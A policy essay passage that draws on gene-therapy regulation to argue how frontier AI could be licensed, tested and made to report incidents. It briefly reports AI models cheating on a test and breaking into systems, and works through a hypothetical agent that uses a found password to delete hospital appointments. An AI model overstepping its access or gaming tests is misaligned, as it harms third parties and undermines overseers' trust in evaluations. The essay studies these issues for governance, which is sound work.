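3. **Ethics review.** Boards at the institutions running a trial check that the researchers are recruiting suitable patients, and that those patients understand what they are agreeing to.
4. **Trial phases.** Usually a small phase 1 trial looks at safety, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit, and phase 3 tests the treatment in more people. Vertex combined all three in one study with no comparison group. Its patients had suffered at least two severe pain crises in each of the previous two years, and the treatment counted as a success if a patient then went 12 months in a row without one.
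5. **Marketing approval.** Vertex applied in April 2023, and the FDA approved Casgevy that December for patients aged 12 and over with recurrent crises.
6. **Long-term follow-up.** Vertex must follow 250 patients for 15 years each and send in its final report by the end of 2043.

The trial results were good but came from few people. Vertex had treated 44 patients, and 31 had been followed for long enough to judge. Of those, 29 (93.5 per cent) met the 12-month target, according to the FDA. With only 31 patients, the true success rate could plausibly lie between about 79 and 99 per cent. The FDA accepted this uncertainty because the disease is serious and most patients had no good alternative. A regulator would find it harder to accept similar uncertainty for a general AI model, because the model's benefits and harms often fall on different people.

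The FDA also examined how Vertex makes the product. *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Kwilas, 2023) records that FDA inspectors visited four manufacturing and testing sites before approval. The agency rejected Vertex's first attempt to show that the factories it wanted to use made equivalent cells, and asked for a better analysis. The FDA approved the treatment in December 2023 although some questions about shipping and storage were still open, and gave Vertex until the end of 2024 to answer them.

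FDA's *BLA Approval* (2023) requires Vertex to submit any later changes in manufacturing, testing or labelling for review. The FDA also ordered the 15-year study because it concluded that waiting for doctors to report problems would not be enough to detect cancers or misplaced edits. An AI licence would need equivalents of both requirements, and its rule on changes would have to cover further training.

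### Two regulators, one treatment, different age limits

On 1 July 2026 the FDA (2026) extended its approval of Casgevy to children aged two and over, for sickle-cell disease and beta thalassaemia, a related condition whose severe form requires regular blood transfusions. The agency had no trial in the youngest children. According to Contemporary Pediatrics (2026), it extrapolated to those under five from the product's characteristics and from results in children aged 5 to 11, and finished the review 53 days after the filing. In October Britain's medicines regulator extended its own approval only to children aged five and over (MHRA, 2026).

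Approval can be quick when the regulator already knows the product, which partly answers the complaint that authorisation is too slow for AI. The FDA took eight months to review the first application and less than two to review the second. But the second review was short because the treatment had not changed, whereas developers usually release a new AI model because it can do things the old one could not.

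The different age limits do little harm in medicine, where a three-year-old can have the treatment in Boston but not yet in London. With AI, people can easily use a hosted model approved in another country unless the developer blocks foreign users, and a regulator that refuses to approve open weights cannot keep them out. National authorisation would therefore protect residents less well from AI than from medicines, even if the AI regulator were as competent as the medicines regulator.

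The extension to children also shows why regulators have to judge the whole course of treatment, not just the edited cells. AABB's *Gene Therapy May Be Effective for Younger Pediatric Patients With SCD, TDT* (2025) reports that in a trial of 13 children with beta thalassaemia, one died of complications from the preparatory chemotherapy. No patient can have the edited cells without that kind of preparation. Similarly, testing an AI model on its own could miss dangers that appear when a company connects it to the internet, gives it passwords or runs many copies together.

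### Public review at NIH, and why it ended

For years, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee also discussed selected plans for American gene therapy trials in public. It advised NIH, the research funder that issued the 1976 guidelines. The FDA held the legal power to stop a trial, so the committee contributed expert advice that anyone could hear.

NIH ended this review in April 2019, though some accounts still describe it as part of the system. The agency also stopped registering trial plans, gave the committee a wider brief covering new biotechnologies and renamed it the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee. NIH had already narrowed the review after consulting the Institute of Medicine, according to its *Revised Review Process for Human Gene Transfer Protocols* (2022). The committee had historically reviewed about 20 per cent of trial plans in public, but NIH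 says only 1 per cent qualified under the criteria that applied from 2016.

NIH's main reason was that researchers had to send the same plans, annual reports and notices of serious side effects to both NIH and the FDA. Researchers in other areas of clinical research did not have to do this. By then the FDA had licensed gene therapies, and local committees were reviewing every trial for biosafety. NIH concluded that there was no longer enough evidence to justify special treatment for the field.

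The objections, which NIH (2019) summarised when it announced the decision, were mostly about openness. Some argued that genome editing raised new unknowns and that neither the FDA nor local ethics boards would replace a public discussion. Others said that local biosafety committees had relied on the national committee's expertise. One commenter questioned the 1 per cent figure, suggesting that the members might have chosen to review more trials if NIH had let them. This doubt is reasonable, because a low number of reviews under strict criteria does not prove that few trials deserved one. Donald Kohn, a gene therapy researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Young that it was time to stop reviewing every protocol, but that the committee still had an important role as an open forum.

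For AI, the committee is a better precedent for starting a public review than for keeping one. Its special scrutiny made sense while a technology was unfamiliar, and NIH withdrew it once other bodies could do the work. AI has no counterpart to the FDA that would make a public committee redundant. A drafter could have such a committee review the first examples of each new kind of system and specify in advance what would end its role, such as the creation of a national regulator with its own testing staff. But the caseload might not shrink as it did in gene therapy, because new gene therapy trials often resembled old ones, while each generation of frontier models brings abilities that nobody has reviewed.

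### Britain's licence for mitochondrial donation

Britain uses a much tighter form of approval for mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. If that DNA is faulty, the child may have a fatal disease. In pronuclear transfer, the technique used in Britain, doctors remove the nuclear DNA from a donor's fertilised egg and replace it with the parents' nuclear DNA, taken from the mother's fertilised egg. The baby then has the parents' nuclear DNA and mostly the donor's mitochondria. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so the technique raises some of the same concerns as genome editing, although it does not edit the genome.

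Parliament changed the law in 2015 to allow the treatment. Two years later a clinic in Newcastle received the only licence to offer it, and the first cases won approval in 2018, according to RTÉ. Even with a licence, the clinic needs the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to approve each patient's application. The HFEA approves treatment only for people at very high risk of passing on serious mitochondrial disease who have no other suitable option, and it publishes its decisions.

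The HFEA reports that it had approved 35 patients by 1 July 2025, and that 25 of them had undergone the procedure. Lab Online's *Eight babies born in UK following mitochondrial donation* reports that the clinic's published study covered 22 patients, eight of whom became pregnant. Seven women had given birth to eight babies, including a pair of identical twins. Newcastle Hospitals reports that none of the eight babies shows signs of mitochondrial disease. Some carry low levels of the faulty DNA, because a few of the mother's mitochondria move across with the nucleus.

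The British system is strong because Parliament first decided that one purpose was acceptable, and the authority then applied that decision to individual patients. Regulators did not have to settle the ethics of the technique for each application. A body that licensed AI uses without an earlier political decision of this kind would have to settle the ethics itself, case by case.

Elsewhere, clinics sell mitochondrial replacement for a purpose that Parliament did not allow. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, summarises an investigation by the journal Nature. It found clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas offering the technique to women without mitochondrial disease, as a way to improve their chances with IVF. One clinic in Kyiv advertises packages from $7,400. The evidence for this use is very weak. A 2019 study of 30 participants resulted in one birth and a 2023 study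 of 25 resulted in six, and neither study had a comparison group. Children born this way may also receive no follow-up, even though mice with mixed mitochondrial DNA have seemed healthy at birth and developed heart and muscle problems later.

Approving one patient at a time is also possible only because there are so few, about five a year. No authority could examine each use of a chatbot, but case-by-case approval could work for a small number of exceptional permissions in AI, such as letting a named security company use a model with its safeguards removed. The authority would license the organisation and separately approve the purpose, as the HFEA licenses the clinic and separately approves each patient.

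### Should the regulator judge the technology or its uses?

Britain wrote a law for one technique, whereas the United States mostly fits new biotechnology into existing laws. In the Microsoft podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz discuss what AI could learn from the American approach. Alta Charo, an emerita professor of law and bioethics who has advised the FDA, summarizes it: "we don't regulate genome editing; we regulate the things that use genome editing". Laboratory rules cover laboratory work, the FDA regulates medical treatments, and the environmental and agricultural agencies oversee proposed releases of edited organisms.

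Charo bases this on a distinction between hazard and risk. A hazard is something that can go wrong, such as an edit in the wrong place. Risk also includes how likely the hazard is to cause harm, which depends on the application. A misplaced edit in a dish of cells may spoil an experiment, while the same mistake in a patient's stem cells could last for life. Both cases use the same technology, so a rule aimed at it would be too strict for the dish or too lenient for the patient.

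The distinction also helps decide when a regulator should step in. In the United States, a company needs approval before it sells a new drug, but it can sell most foods made of familiar ingredients without asking, and the FDA acts if a problem appears. Charo explains that the choice depends on how unfamiliar the product is and how badly it could hurt someone. By that reasoning, an AI tool that recommends chemotherapy doses would need approval before sale, while one that suggests recipes would not.

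Her slogan oversimplifies a little, even for genetics. American oversight starts with the technique in the laboratory, where institutional biosafety committees review research because it uses recombinant DNA, before anyone has a product to sell. It shifts to the application later. Charo also admits that old laws can leave gaps. When scientists edited mosquitoes so that they could not transmit dengue fever, nobody was sure whether the insects were pests or had received a veterinary drug, and the agencies took some time to agree on who was responsible.

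People who want regulators to approve AI models themselves, rather than each use, argue that a general-purpose model has to be judged before anyone knows its uses, because customers think of new ones after its release. Criminals will not apply for permission to use a model in a cyberattack, so a regulator that approves only uses would never see the applications it most needs to refuse. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased and had no approved use.

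A detail of the Casgevy review supports this side. The FDA decided not to require samples of every batch because each batch is made from one patient's cells and treats only that patient, so a failed batch has minimal effect on public health. A hosted AI model, by contrast, serves millions of people from one set of weights, so a flaw in it reaches all of them. It would also be wasteful for a bank regulator, a medical regulator and a school authority each to test the same model for the same flaw, and most of them could not do it well.

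Daniel Kluttz, who runs Microsoft's reviews of sensitive AI uses, agrees with Charo but concedes that genome editing is not a "one-to-one analogy", because AI applications are built on a general model. His team considers whether a system could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or harm human rights. Those questions suit particular uses, yet the review he remembers best was for Bing Chat, a chatbot built on GPT-4 that users could ask about almost anything. Microsoft sells AI models and applications, so it would bear much of the cost of model-level approval.

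Each side is right about a different set of harms. Whether a model treats loan applicants fairly depends on how a bank uses it, so a regulator would learn little by examining the model alone. The ability to break into a well-defended network is dangerous no matter who has it, and the people most likely to abuse it will not cooperate with a regulator. A sensible division would therefore have one regulator examine frontier models for a short list of such abilities and leave everything else to the authorities that already oversee banks, hospitals and schools. The list has to stay short because, if it grew to cover bias, misinformation and effects on jobs, the model regulator would again be guessing how models will be used.

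### How outsiders test AI at the end of 2026

Outside testing of frontier models is now serious, but it does not yet amount to authorisation. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The designers had hardened the network and planted no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of $168 worth of computing. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

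In Charo's terms, the institute measured a hazard. It tested the models with their safeguards switched off, on a network nobody was defending, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than the institute had intended. A criminal using the public version would face safeguards and probably a security team defending the network. But safeguards can fail, and the institute thinks the hazard is large enough to support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models' cyber abilities. No American regulator had to approve either model, so OpenAI decided for itself whether its safeguards were good enough to sell the models.

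The evaluation group METR did something closer to an FDA review when it examined Anthropic's own case that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in October, METR agreed with the conclusion as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

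A medicines regulator that reached the same view could send the application back, whereas METR could only publish its opinion. METR's reasons also matter for any licence based on the review, because if a model is safe mainly because it lacks ability, the licence should expire when a more capable version arrives.

A White House accord that technology executives signed in September may give outsiders a stronger position. Under it, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know the standards they are meant to apply. The companies will also choose and pay the auditors, an arrangement that has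 caused conflicts of interest in financial auditing. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures without having any power to keep a model off the market.

Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bill was not law as of early December. The final text would also have to cover testing and internal use to close the gap that OpenAI's July incident exposed.

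| Step | Casgevy in the United States | Frontier AI in the United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to begin | FDA, before the first patient | None needed to train a model or use it internally |
| Evidence | Company's trial, reviewed by the FDA | Company's own tests, with some outside testing |
| Inspection | FDA inspectors at manufacturing sites | Auditors chosen by the companies, promised by 31 December |
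| Permission to sell | FDA | None needed; the MONITOR Act would require it |
| Later changes | FDA review | Company decides |

### What a clean test result proves

If Congress passed such a law, the regulator would have to decide how much testing is enough. Statistics can partly answer this question, and they show that a long list of passed tests provides less assurance than it may seem to.

The calculation needs one defined harm. For Casgevy, graft failure, in which the infused cells do not take hold in the bone marrow, is suitable because it happened to none of the 44 patients in the trial. Patients did come to other harm. All of them had chemotherapy, with side effects such as mouth sores and fever, and one died of respiratory failure caused by COVID-19, which the investigators did not attribute to the treatment, according to *Clinical data comparison for FDA-approved gene therapies in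 sickle cell disease*.

Suppose the true chance of graft failure is *p* for each patient. The chance of seeing no failures in 44 patients is then (1 − *p*)⁴⁴, which is about 1 per cent if *p* is 10 per cent. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5 per cent, which here is 6.6 per cent. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of patients, and 3/44 gives 6.8 per cent. Doctors who have seen no graft failure in 44 patients therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 15. If the 250 patients in the required follow-up study all avoid a particular harm, the upper bound for that harm will still be 1.2 per cent.

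AI developers can run far more tests than that. If a model shows no failures in 10,000 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent. But *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users. If each used the model only once a week, a bound of 0.03 per cent would allow up to 360,000 failures a week, though the real number could be zero. To lower the bound to one failure a week, the developer would need about 3.6 billion tests without a failure.

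Hundreds of thousands of bad restaurant recommendations would be a nuisance, but a single successful attack on a hospital could kill people. A regulator should therefore set the number of tests separately for each kind of harm, and say openly that for the worst harms no practical number of clean results is enough.

The bound also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, which is often untrue of AI tests. If 1 per cent of real requests take a form that the testers never thought of, and the model fails on a tenth of those, it could pass all 10,000 tests and still fail on 0.1 per cent of real requests. That is more than three times the supposed upper bound, and would mean 1.2 million failures a week. Passing another million tests of the same kind would lower the calculated bound without correcting the error.

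Gene therapy has the same problem on a smaller scale. People's genomes differ, so CRISPR might cut in the wrong place in a patient with a DNA variant that the laboratory samples did not include. The FDA told Vertex to repeat its search for possible wrong cuts using every variant carried on at least 0.5 per cent of chromosomes in any of five continental populations, and to check trial patients for the variants that mattered. When the FDA extended the treatment to two-year-olds based on results in older children, it again assumed that one group is a good guide to another. It had biological reasons to expect this, but nobody has an equally good theory of how an AI model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

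Deliberate misuse makes this problem worse, because an attacker does not send a random sample of requests. If one attempt in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards, someone who automates 30,000 independent attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A clean test result is also weak evidence of safety if the model cheated on the test, as Kimi K3 did.

A failed safety test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. The UK AI Security Institute established that GPT-6 Astra can take over a hardened network, and a single genuine success would have been enough to prove it. Testing is therefore a good basis for refusing a licence or attaching conditions to it, but a weak basis for certifying that a model is safe. A drafter should avoid wording that lets a company present a passed test as an official guarantee.

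### Approving a model in stages

Trial phases suggest a way to manage this uncertainty. The sickle-cell trial had treated only 44 people when the FDA let Vertex sell Casgevy for that disease, so an unexpected harm in the trial would have reached few patients. A regulator could similarly limit how many people use a new model at first. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a limit of 100,000 uses a week would keep the expected number of failures to 30 or fewer a week, if the tests resembled real use. If those 100,000 uses brought no failure, the bound would fall to 0.003 per cent, and the regulator could raise the limit. This evidence would also be better than the test results because it would come from people using the model for their own purposes.

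The licence would have to specify who may use the model at each stage, what evidence is needed to move to the next stage, and how much further training would require starting again from the first. It should also cover internal use, because a company's staff are often the first users of a powerful model. Minor changes could have a short review, like the 53 days for Casgevy's extension, so that models don't go out of date while waiting for approval.

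Staging works best for common failures that somebody notices quickly. It offers little protection against a rare catastrophe, which could happen in the first week, or against attackers who wait until access is wide. Before anyone outside the company gets access, the regulator therefore has to examine what the model can do and how securely the company holds it. The regulator also cannot limit the number of users once a developer has published the weights, so an open-weight model would have to meet the standard of the final stage before its release.

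## Copying registers, incident reports and expert panels

A licence that widens access in stages depends on reports of failures at each stage. Governments give up less power by sharing such reports, keeping registers and appointing experts than by agreeing to a pause or a licence, because each state still decides what to do with the information. All three have been used in genetics for decades, and American officials examined one failure in detail.

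### WHO's registry

WHO's Human Genome Editing Registry draws on trials that researchers have entered in national or other recognised registries. Researchers cannot send their plans to WHO. WHO gathers the records on a common platform and, according to its *Human Genome Editing Registry* (2020), a filter searches that platform for terms such as "gene editing" and "CRISPR". The results make up the registry. A listing does not mean that WHO endorses the trial.

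WHO can't compel anyone to register. Its expert committee called failing to register a "fundamental violation" of responsible science, but legal duties differ by country. Medical journals also expect registration.

A keyword search misses trials described in other words and picks up some that don't belong. WHO's *Human Genome Editing Registry* page gives no total of trials listed, and any total would depend partly on the filter. WHO planned a second phase to cover laboratory research on embryos, such as Egli's experiments, but its *Human Genome Editing (HGE) Registry* page still describes a database of clinical trials. *Inadequate reporting quality of registered genome editing trials* examined trials that the registry listed in November 2020 and found the entries poorly reported.

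Registration can also be misused. The committee warned that unscrupulous clinics had registered stem cell procedures to make them look like properly approved trials (Medical Xpress, 2021). It wanted WHO to ensure that an ethics committee had approved every study in the database.

An international AI register could also draw on national ones, so companies would not have to file twice. Every national form would need a compulsory field, such as one for whether a model had reached a defined level of hacking ability, because a keyword search would miss too much. The international register would also have to include unreleased models, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face in July.

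### A channel for reporting dangerous research

A register does little about people who avoid it, so WHO's committee also recommended a way to report illegal, unethical or unsafe research. WHO's chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said people could alert WHO, which could then demand action from authorities in the country concerned, according to the Manila Bulletin (2021).

It is unclear whether WHO ever opened this channel. WHO still lists the reporting of illegal, unregistered or unsafe research as a challenge in the field. GEN reported that the committee also asked for a review of its recommendations within three years, which would have been by 2024.

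Even a working channel would depend on a national authority willing to act. For AI, the person with something to report will often be a company employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement. An international address for complaints would be of little use to that employee unless national law stopped the company from suing or dismissing them.

### Jesse Gelsinger and the missing reports

In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a mild form of an inherited disorder in which ammonia builds up in the blood, and he controlled it with diet and drugs. The trial tested safety, so nobody expected it to improve his health. Doctors infused his liver with a disabled cold virus, known as an adenoviral vector, that carried a working copy of the faulty gene. His immune system reacted violently to the virus,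 and he died four days later.

The researchers reported Gelsinger's death at once. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes how they had been much slower to report earlier warnings. Some earlier participants had shown liver damage severe enough to halt the study under its own rules, but the researchers did not immediately tell the FDA. They were also late in reporting that monkeys had died after receiving about 15 times Gelsinger's dose. According to Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019), nobody had told Gelsinger about the other patients' side effects or the monkeys' deaths.

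NIH then asked everyone running trials with similar viruses for their safety data. The replies described 691 serious adverse events, 652 of which NIH had never seen, according to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*. Researchers had reported only 39, or 5.6 per cent, promptly. NIH later raised the total to 970, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS*.

A serious adverse event is any death, life-threatening episode, hospital stay or comparable event during a trial, whatever the cause. These figures therefore do not show that gene therapy harmed 691 people. Many of the patients were already gravely ill. Patterson (2000), who ran the NIH office that should have received the reports, told the Senate that most events came from the underlying disease, other drugs such as chemotherapy, or known effects such as fever.

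The researchers had generally told the government about these events. Raub (2000), a health department official, testified that researchers had reported the events to the FDA properly and on time. The Pennsylvania team's delays were therefore worse than the usual failure, which was to tell the FDA but not the other agency.

That failure still mattered, because the FDA had to keep the reports confidential while NIH could publish them and warn other researchers. Peter Lurie of the campaign group Public Citizen thought the debate about NIH missed the point and, in *Letter in the Washington Post on Death of Jesse Gelsinger in Study* (2000), blamed the FDA for not disclosing what it already knew.

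NIH and the FDA had different reporting rules for researchers. NIH required immediate reports of every serious event, even if the treatment had not caused it. The FDA required reports only of serious and unexpected events associated with the treatment, within 15 days, or seven if they were fatal or life-threatening. Some researchers and companies also marked their reports to NIH as confidential. NIH could have withdrawn an institution's funding, and it had reminded every researcher in writing of the duty to report. Neither the threat nor the reminders had worked, and officials told a Senate hearing that they had "no explanation", according to California Healthline.

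### What changed, and what later disappeared

The two agencies made several changes over the next five years:

- From December 1999, the FDA notified NIH every week of the adverse event reports it had received.
- From March 2000, companies had to give the FDA their plans for monitoring a trial, and the agencies began holding public meetings on safety.
- In October 2000, NIH changed its guidelines so that nobody could join a trial before its advisory committee had finished with the plan.
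- In November 2001, NIH adopted reporting criteria and deadlines in line with the FDA's, so researchers could send the same information to both. NIH (2001) expected this to improve compliance.
- In 2004, the agencies opened GeMCRIS, a public database of gene therapy trials through which researchers could also report adverse events.

When NIH matched its rules to the FDA's, it stopped asking for immediate reports of events that researchers considered expected or unrelated. Three members of an NIH working group had opposed this, arguing in NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000) that researchers should report every serious event in real time because so little was known about the field. Advisory committee members who opposed that approach worried that important reports would get lost among trivial ones, and that non-experts would misread raw data.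 NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (2000) record that the discussion ended in a stalemate.

The dissenters had a good point about new technologies, because a researcher who has never seen a side effect before may wrongly dismiss it as unrelated. But a rule that almost everyone ignores produces less information than a narrower one that people follow.

Young reports that when NIH gave up its separate role in 2019, it stopped accepting safety reports and eliminated GeMCRIS. In a comment published by NIH (2018), one of Gelsinger's parents had called it "a great mistake" to give the FDA sole authority, and recalled that the FDA had dropped an earlier network for sharing adverse event data before the 1999 trial. NIH's particular contribution had been making information public, and agencies can easily lose such a function when they remove duplication.

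### Why AI needs a shared record

Developers of frontier AI must already report some incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. Several of the law's categories of incident apply only if someone is hurt or killed, so a break-in that injures nobody may not count. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public receives only anonymised summaries, which repeats part of the problem with the FDA.

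Neither law creates an international register. In Barbados, Guterres called for countries to share reports of incidents and near misses, which would be a step towards one, but he did not say who would receive the reports.

A shared register could help detect faults that a single company might miss. Suppose ten companies use similar methods and the same hidden fault causes an average of one incident a year at each. If the incidents occur independently, a single company has only a 26 per cent chance of having two or more in a year, the minimum needed to suspect a pattern. A register collecting reports from all ten would almost certainly have at least two.

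If the companies reported only 5.6 per cent of incidents, the rate at which NIH had received prompt reports, the register's chance of receiving two reports would fall to 11 per cent. If they reported half, it would be 96 per cent. A register can therefore reveal recurring faults even when many incidents go unreported, but it can't reveal a rare danger if the only company that has seen it doesn't report it.

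### An AI incident, worked through

In a hypothetical case, a company called Alder sells access to a hosted model, Alder 4, which a delivery firm uses as an agent to rearrange its schedule. One night the agent finds a password in a shared file, enters a hospital's booking system and deletes 212 appointments that clash with the firm's deliveries. Staff restore them by noon, and nobody is hurt. A useful report might look like this.

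| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Alder 4, in the version released on 20 April; weights not published |
| Developer and user | Alder; a delivery firm using Alder's interface |
| What happened | At 02:00 on 3 May, the agent used a password without permission and deleted 212 hospital appointments |
| Actual severity | Low: ten hours' disruption, no injuries |
| Possible severity | High: the password also gave access to medication records |
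| Safeguards active | Alder's monitoring raised an alert at 02:10, but nobody read it until 08:00. The delivery firm had switched off human approval |
| Model's role | Probable cause, according to the activity logs |
| Can it happen again? | Alder reproduced the behaviour in 3 of 50 tests |
| Extent of use | 40,000 customers ran agents on this version that week |
| Response | Alder made human approval compulsory for all customers on 3 May |

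The FDA's definition of a serious event would not cover this case, because nobody died, was hospitalised or came close to either. Reports need a separate line for possible severity so that near misses count. The number of customers matters because ten incidents among 40,000 customers is a much lower rate than ten among 50. The entry on safeguards shows that the monitoring detected the problem, so Alder needs someone on duty at night more than it needs a better detector.

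The rules should also specify who learns of the incident and when. A reasonable timetable for this case would be:

1. On the same day, Alder tells the hospital and the delivery firm.
2. Within 24 hours, Alder sends its national regulator a short notice, even if it does not yet know the cause.
3. Within seven days, the regulator warns its foreign counterparts and other developers whose agents might behave in the same way.
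4. Within 15 days, Alder files the full report and adds to it later if necessary.
5. Within 90 days, the international register publishes a version that leaves out the hospital's name and any details that would help an attacker.

The first notice has to come sooner than in gene therapy because thousands of other customers are still using the model, whereas doctors can wait before treating the next patient. The text must also define when the reporting period starts. The FDA counts from when a company receives the information. If an automatic alert counts as receipt, Alder's 24 hours began at 02:10, but if a person has to read the alert, they began at 08:00. With the later start, a company could gain time by leaving its alerts unread.

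### Secrets, security and lawsuits

**Trade secrets** were the excuse for withholding some reports from NIH. In September 1999 the advisory committee answered that nobody should mark an adverse event report as confidential, and that the report should contain no trade secrets. NIH (2000) took up the question after a year of public debate. The committee's approach should work for most AI incidents, because outsiders can learn from what Alder 4 did without knowing how Alder trained it. If the fault lies in the training method, the company could describe the method in a confidential annex for the regulator. The regulator would then need the power to publish a warning without the company's consent, as the head of the FDA could when public health required it.

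**Security-sensitive findings** are harder to publish, and medicine offers only a partial solution. Publishing how an agent escaped from a test environment may help somebody repeat it, a risk that doesn't arise from reporting that a virus damages the liver. After Gelsinger's death, the FDA privately contacted the companies running similar trials before the wider discussion began, and NIH wrote to about 70 researchers. An AI regulator could likewise warn the affected developers first and publish the details once they had fixed the fault. The fault may never be fixed in open-weight models, but the register could still publish that the incident happened and how severe it was.

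Companies' fear of liability is reasonable. Gelsinger's family sued within a year and settled out of court. In 2005, according to Steinbrook, the University of Pennsylvania agreed to pay the federal government $517,496, and the hospital that employed one of the investigators agreed to pay $514,622. Medical reporting rules reduce the legal risk by not treating a report as an admission of fault. Researchers have to report events that are only possibly associated with the treatment, and under the FDA's rules a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm. An AI law could copy this and also bar courts from treating a promptly filed report as proof of fault. It should not protect the underlying conduct, or a company could escape the consequences of negligence by reporting it.

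The penalty for failing to report also has to outweigh the burden of reporting. In 2000 the American government proposed fining researchers up to $250,000 and institutions up to $1 million for repeated violations. A frontier AI company would hardly notice either sum, so a drafter should tie the fine to revenue.

### The UN's panel and the Geneva dialogue

Somebody has to analyse the incident reports. An obvious candidate is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, which produces annual reports on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and can publish shorter briefs in between. But its mandate is to synthesise existing research, so it depends heavily on what companies and researchers choose to disclose.

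The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*, its main finding was that both regulation and the science needed to write good rules lag behind what AI can do. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, instead emphasise its evidence of human rights violations, harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. They work for an advocacy group that had proposed such a panel. In his summary, Bengio says science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026).

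Governments, companies, academics and campaigners met to discuss such findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The dialogue cannot make binding decisions. Guterres used it to announce a child safety pledge, a network and a fund to help countries build AI capacity, and an initiative on environmental transparency. None of these is a system for reporting safety incidents.

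The panel's designers disagreed about how close it should be to governments. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says the bloc wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. Governments limited the UN's role to administrative support because UN agencies compete for money and responsibility for AI.

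The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives governments much more influence than the AI panel does. They help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. A government that has approved a summary finds it awkward to dismiss the findings later. But a full assessment takes six or seven years, far too long for AI, and disputes over approval have become harder to settle. The AI panel can report every year partly because governments do not have to approve its text, but this also makes the text easier for them to ignore.

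A drafter could get some of the benefits of both arrangements by letting governments propose questions and requiring them to reply publicly to each report, without letting them change it. The genetics commission of 2020 also wanted governments to endorse its proposed scientific panel, but not to write the panel's advice. Company researchers are among the few people who know the unreleased models, so excluding them from the panel would lose some of that knowledge, but letting them assess their employers' incidents would destroy confidence in the results. They could answer questions and then leave the room while the others drafted the findings. The resolution that created the UN panel did not settle how the panel would adopt its rules of procedure, so a new body's founding text should specify who writes the conflict-of-interest rules and require those rules to be in force before the experts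 examine their first incident.

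## Agreeing on what counts as good for society

An expert panel can find out how often an AI agent deletes hospital appointments, but it has no special authority to decide whether society should want such agents. Geneticists met the same limit in 2015, when the organisers of a gene editing summit held that each proposed use of heritable editing needed "broad societal consensus" as well as evidence of safety. An AI agreement that requires the technology to serve the good of society needs some way to tell whether it does, and requiring broad consensus is the best-known attempt to provide one.

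### Whose agreement, and how much of it

The organisers did not define the phrase. Their full statement, in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), only hints at whose agreement counts. It leaves regulation to each nation but adds that the human genome "is shared among all nations", which suggests that other countries have a say. The organisers also wanted a permanent international forum that included patients, people with disabilities, faith leaders, industry and the general public, among others. The forum would discuss and make recommendations, but the organisers did not ask it to declare when a consensus existed.

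The 2019 moratorium proposal in *Nature* was more definite. *Heritable genome editing and cognitive biases* (Macintosh, 2022) explains that national authorities would judge whether their own country had reached a consensus on heritable editing in general and on the specific use. A simple majority would not be enough, but the signatories did not say how much more agreement they wanted. Under this proposal, other countries could not block a government's plan.

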